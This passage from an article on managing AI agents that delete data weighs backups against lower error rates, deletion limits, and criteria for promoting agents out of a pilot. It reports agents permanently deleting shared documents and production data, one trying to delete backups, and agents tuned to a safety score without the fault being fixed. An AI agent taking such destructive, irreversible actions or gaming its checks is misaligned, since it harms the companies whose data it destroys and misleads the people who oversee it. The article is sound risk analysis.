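expected loss = tasks per year × chance of a destructive error per task × average cost of an error

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a year and deletes something important in 1 of every 1,000. A permanent loss costs $500,000, and a successful recovery costs $2,000 in staff time. The company can either make the agent ten times less likely to err or set up independent backups that work 98 percent of the time. With the backups, an error costs 0.98 × $2,000 + 0.02 × $500,000, or $11,960, on average.

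| | Errors per year | Average cost of an error | Expected loss per year | Chance of at least one permanent loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 10 | $500,000 | $5,000,000 | almost 100% |
| Tenfold lower failure rate | 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | 63% |
| Backups that work 98% of the time | 10 | $11,960 | $119,600 | 18% |
| Both | 1 | $11,960 | $11,960 | 2% |

The backups reduce the expected loss about 42-fold, and the better agent reduces it tenfold. The backups also do more to improve the figures in the last column, which matter to a company that could not survive a single permanent loss.

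Backups beat the tenfold improvement only if they work more than about 90 percent of the time. If they work half the time, the expected loss is still $2.5 million. But it is much easier to test backups than to measure rare errors. Thirty successful restorations in a row are enough to show that recovery fails less than 10 percent of the time, while showing that an agent errs less than once in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 runs without an error. The test restorations have to resemble real incidents, including one in which the agent has tried to delete the backups.

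Restoring a backup cannot undo a sent email, a payment or a leaked password, so the operator has to limit the size of the loss in advance. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that needs a supervisor for any refund above $500. The agent could still issue hundreds of smaller refunds, so the operator also needs a daily limit on the total refunded.

### Conditions for leaving the pilot

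Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organizations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a sandboxed pilot to production, much as aircraft systems must be certified before they enter service. The requirements should be stricter for agents with more autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful when a person reviews its work, but not when its output takes effect immediately.

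They also advise treating any decline in safety as a reason to stop, instead of averaging safety with other scores. Two file-management agents illustrate why. Both complete 80 percent of their tasks, so they have the same accuracy. The first agent's failures are misnamed folders and misplaced files, but the second has twice permanently deleted shared documents and has overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild.

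The team's own safety score can hide the same kind of difference. It equals

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

where a violation of low severity counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent with a severe violation in 1 percent of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent with a minor violation in 4 percent. The scale also ends at 1, so losing a few shared documents and losing a company's only database could count the same. An operator should look at the number of severe violations directly.

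Setting a minimum for consistency needs similar care, because an agent can be consistent and still delete the wrong folder every time. Rabanser and colleagues leave the thresholds to each organization. They mention an industrial safety standard that requires a dangerous failure probability below 1 in 100,000, but few operators could run enough tests to show that an agent meets it.

Before allowing deletions, a team might require that the agent make no attempt to delete anything outside its assigned area in 300 varied tasks, that it have no access to production credentials, and that the team have restored a backup within the past month. Failing any one of these conditions would block the promotion, however good the other results are. Once all three are met, the agent could start by proposing deletions, and later carry out only those that somebody can undo. Rabanser and colleagues warn that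 developers can tune an agent to a score without fixing the underlying fault, and that organizations may use good scores to justify deploying too early.

### Cost, lost usefulness and human error

Thorough testing is expensive, and a small company can't rerun thousands of tasks after every update. It can save money by testing destructive steps more often than other steps and by restarting runs near them instead of from the beginning. Restricted tokens and independent backups need maintenance, but they don't need new sampling whenever the provider changes the model. A company with a small budget should probably set these up first.

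Limits also make agents less useful. An agent without production access can't repair a live service at night, and one that waits for approval does nothing until somebody answers. Delayed deletion and independent backups, by contrast, let the agent keep working. Railway had allowed immediate deletion through its API because customers' automated scripts relied on commands taking effect at once. With the 48-hour delay, those scripts can still delete volumes, but the data takes up storage for two more days.

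People destroy data too, as TV4's investigation concluded. A fair comparison would need error rates for people and agents on the same work, which incident reports don't include. Abdelwahab argues that people know the difference between staging and production, and that they stop and ask for help after a mistake, while agents tend to carry on. The second claim doesn't fit the Prisma and junction cases, in which the agent reported the damage to the developer without being asked, though only after the damage was complete. The cleanup script ran for 103 seconds, too short for most people to notice and intervene.

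Even if an agent made errors at the same rate as a person, it could destroy more data because it can do far more tasks in a day. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so a company that replaces ten employees with ten copies of one agent could see the same misreading ten times in a day. Tested backups and delayed deletion protect the data whether a person or an agent deletes it.
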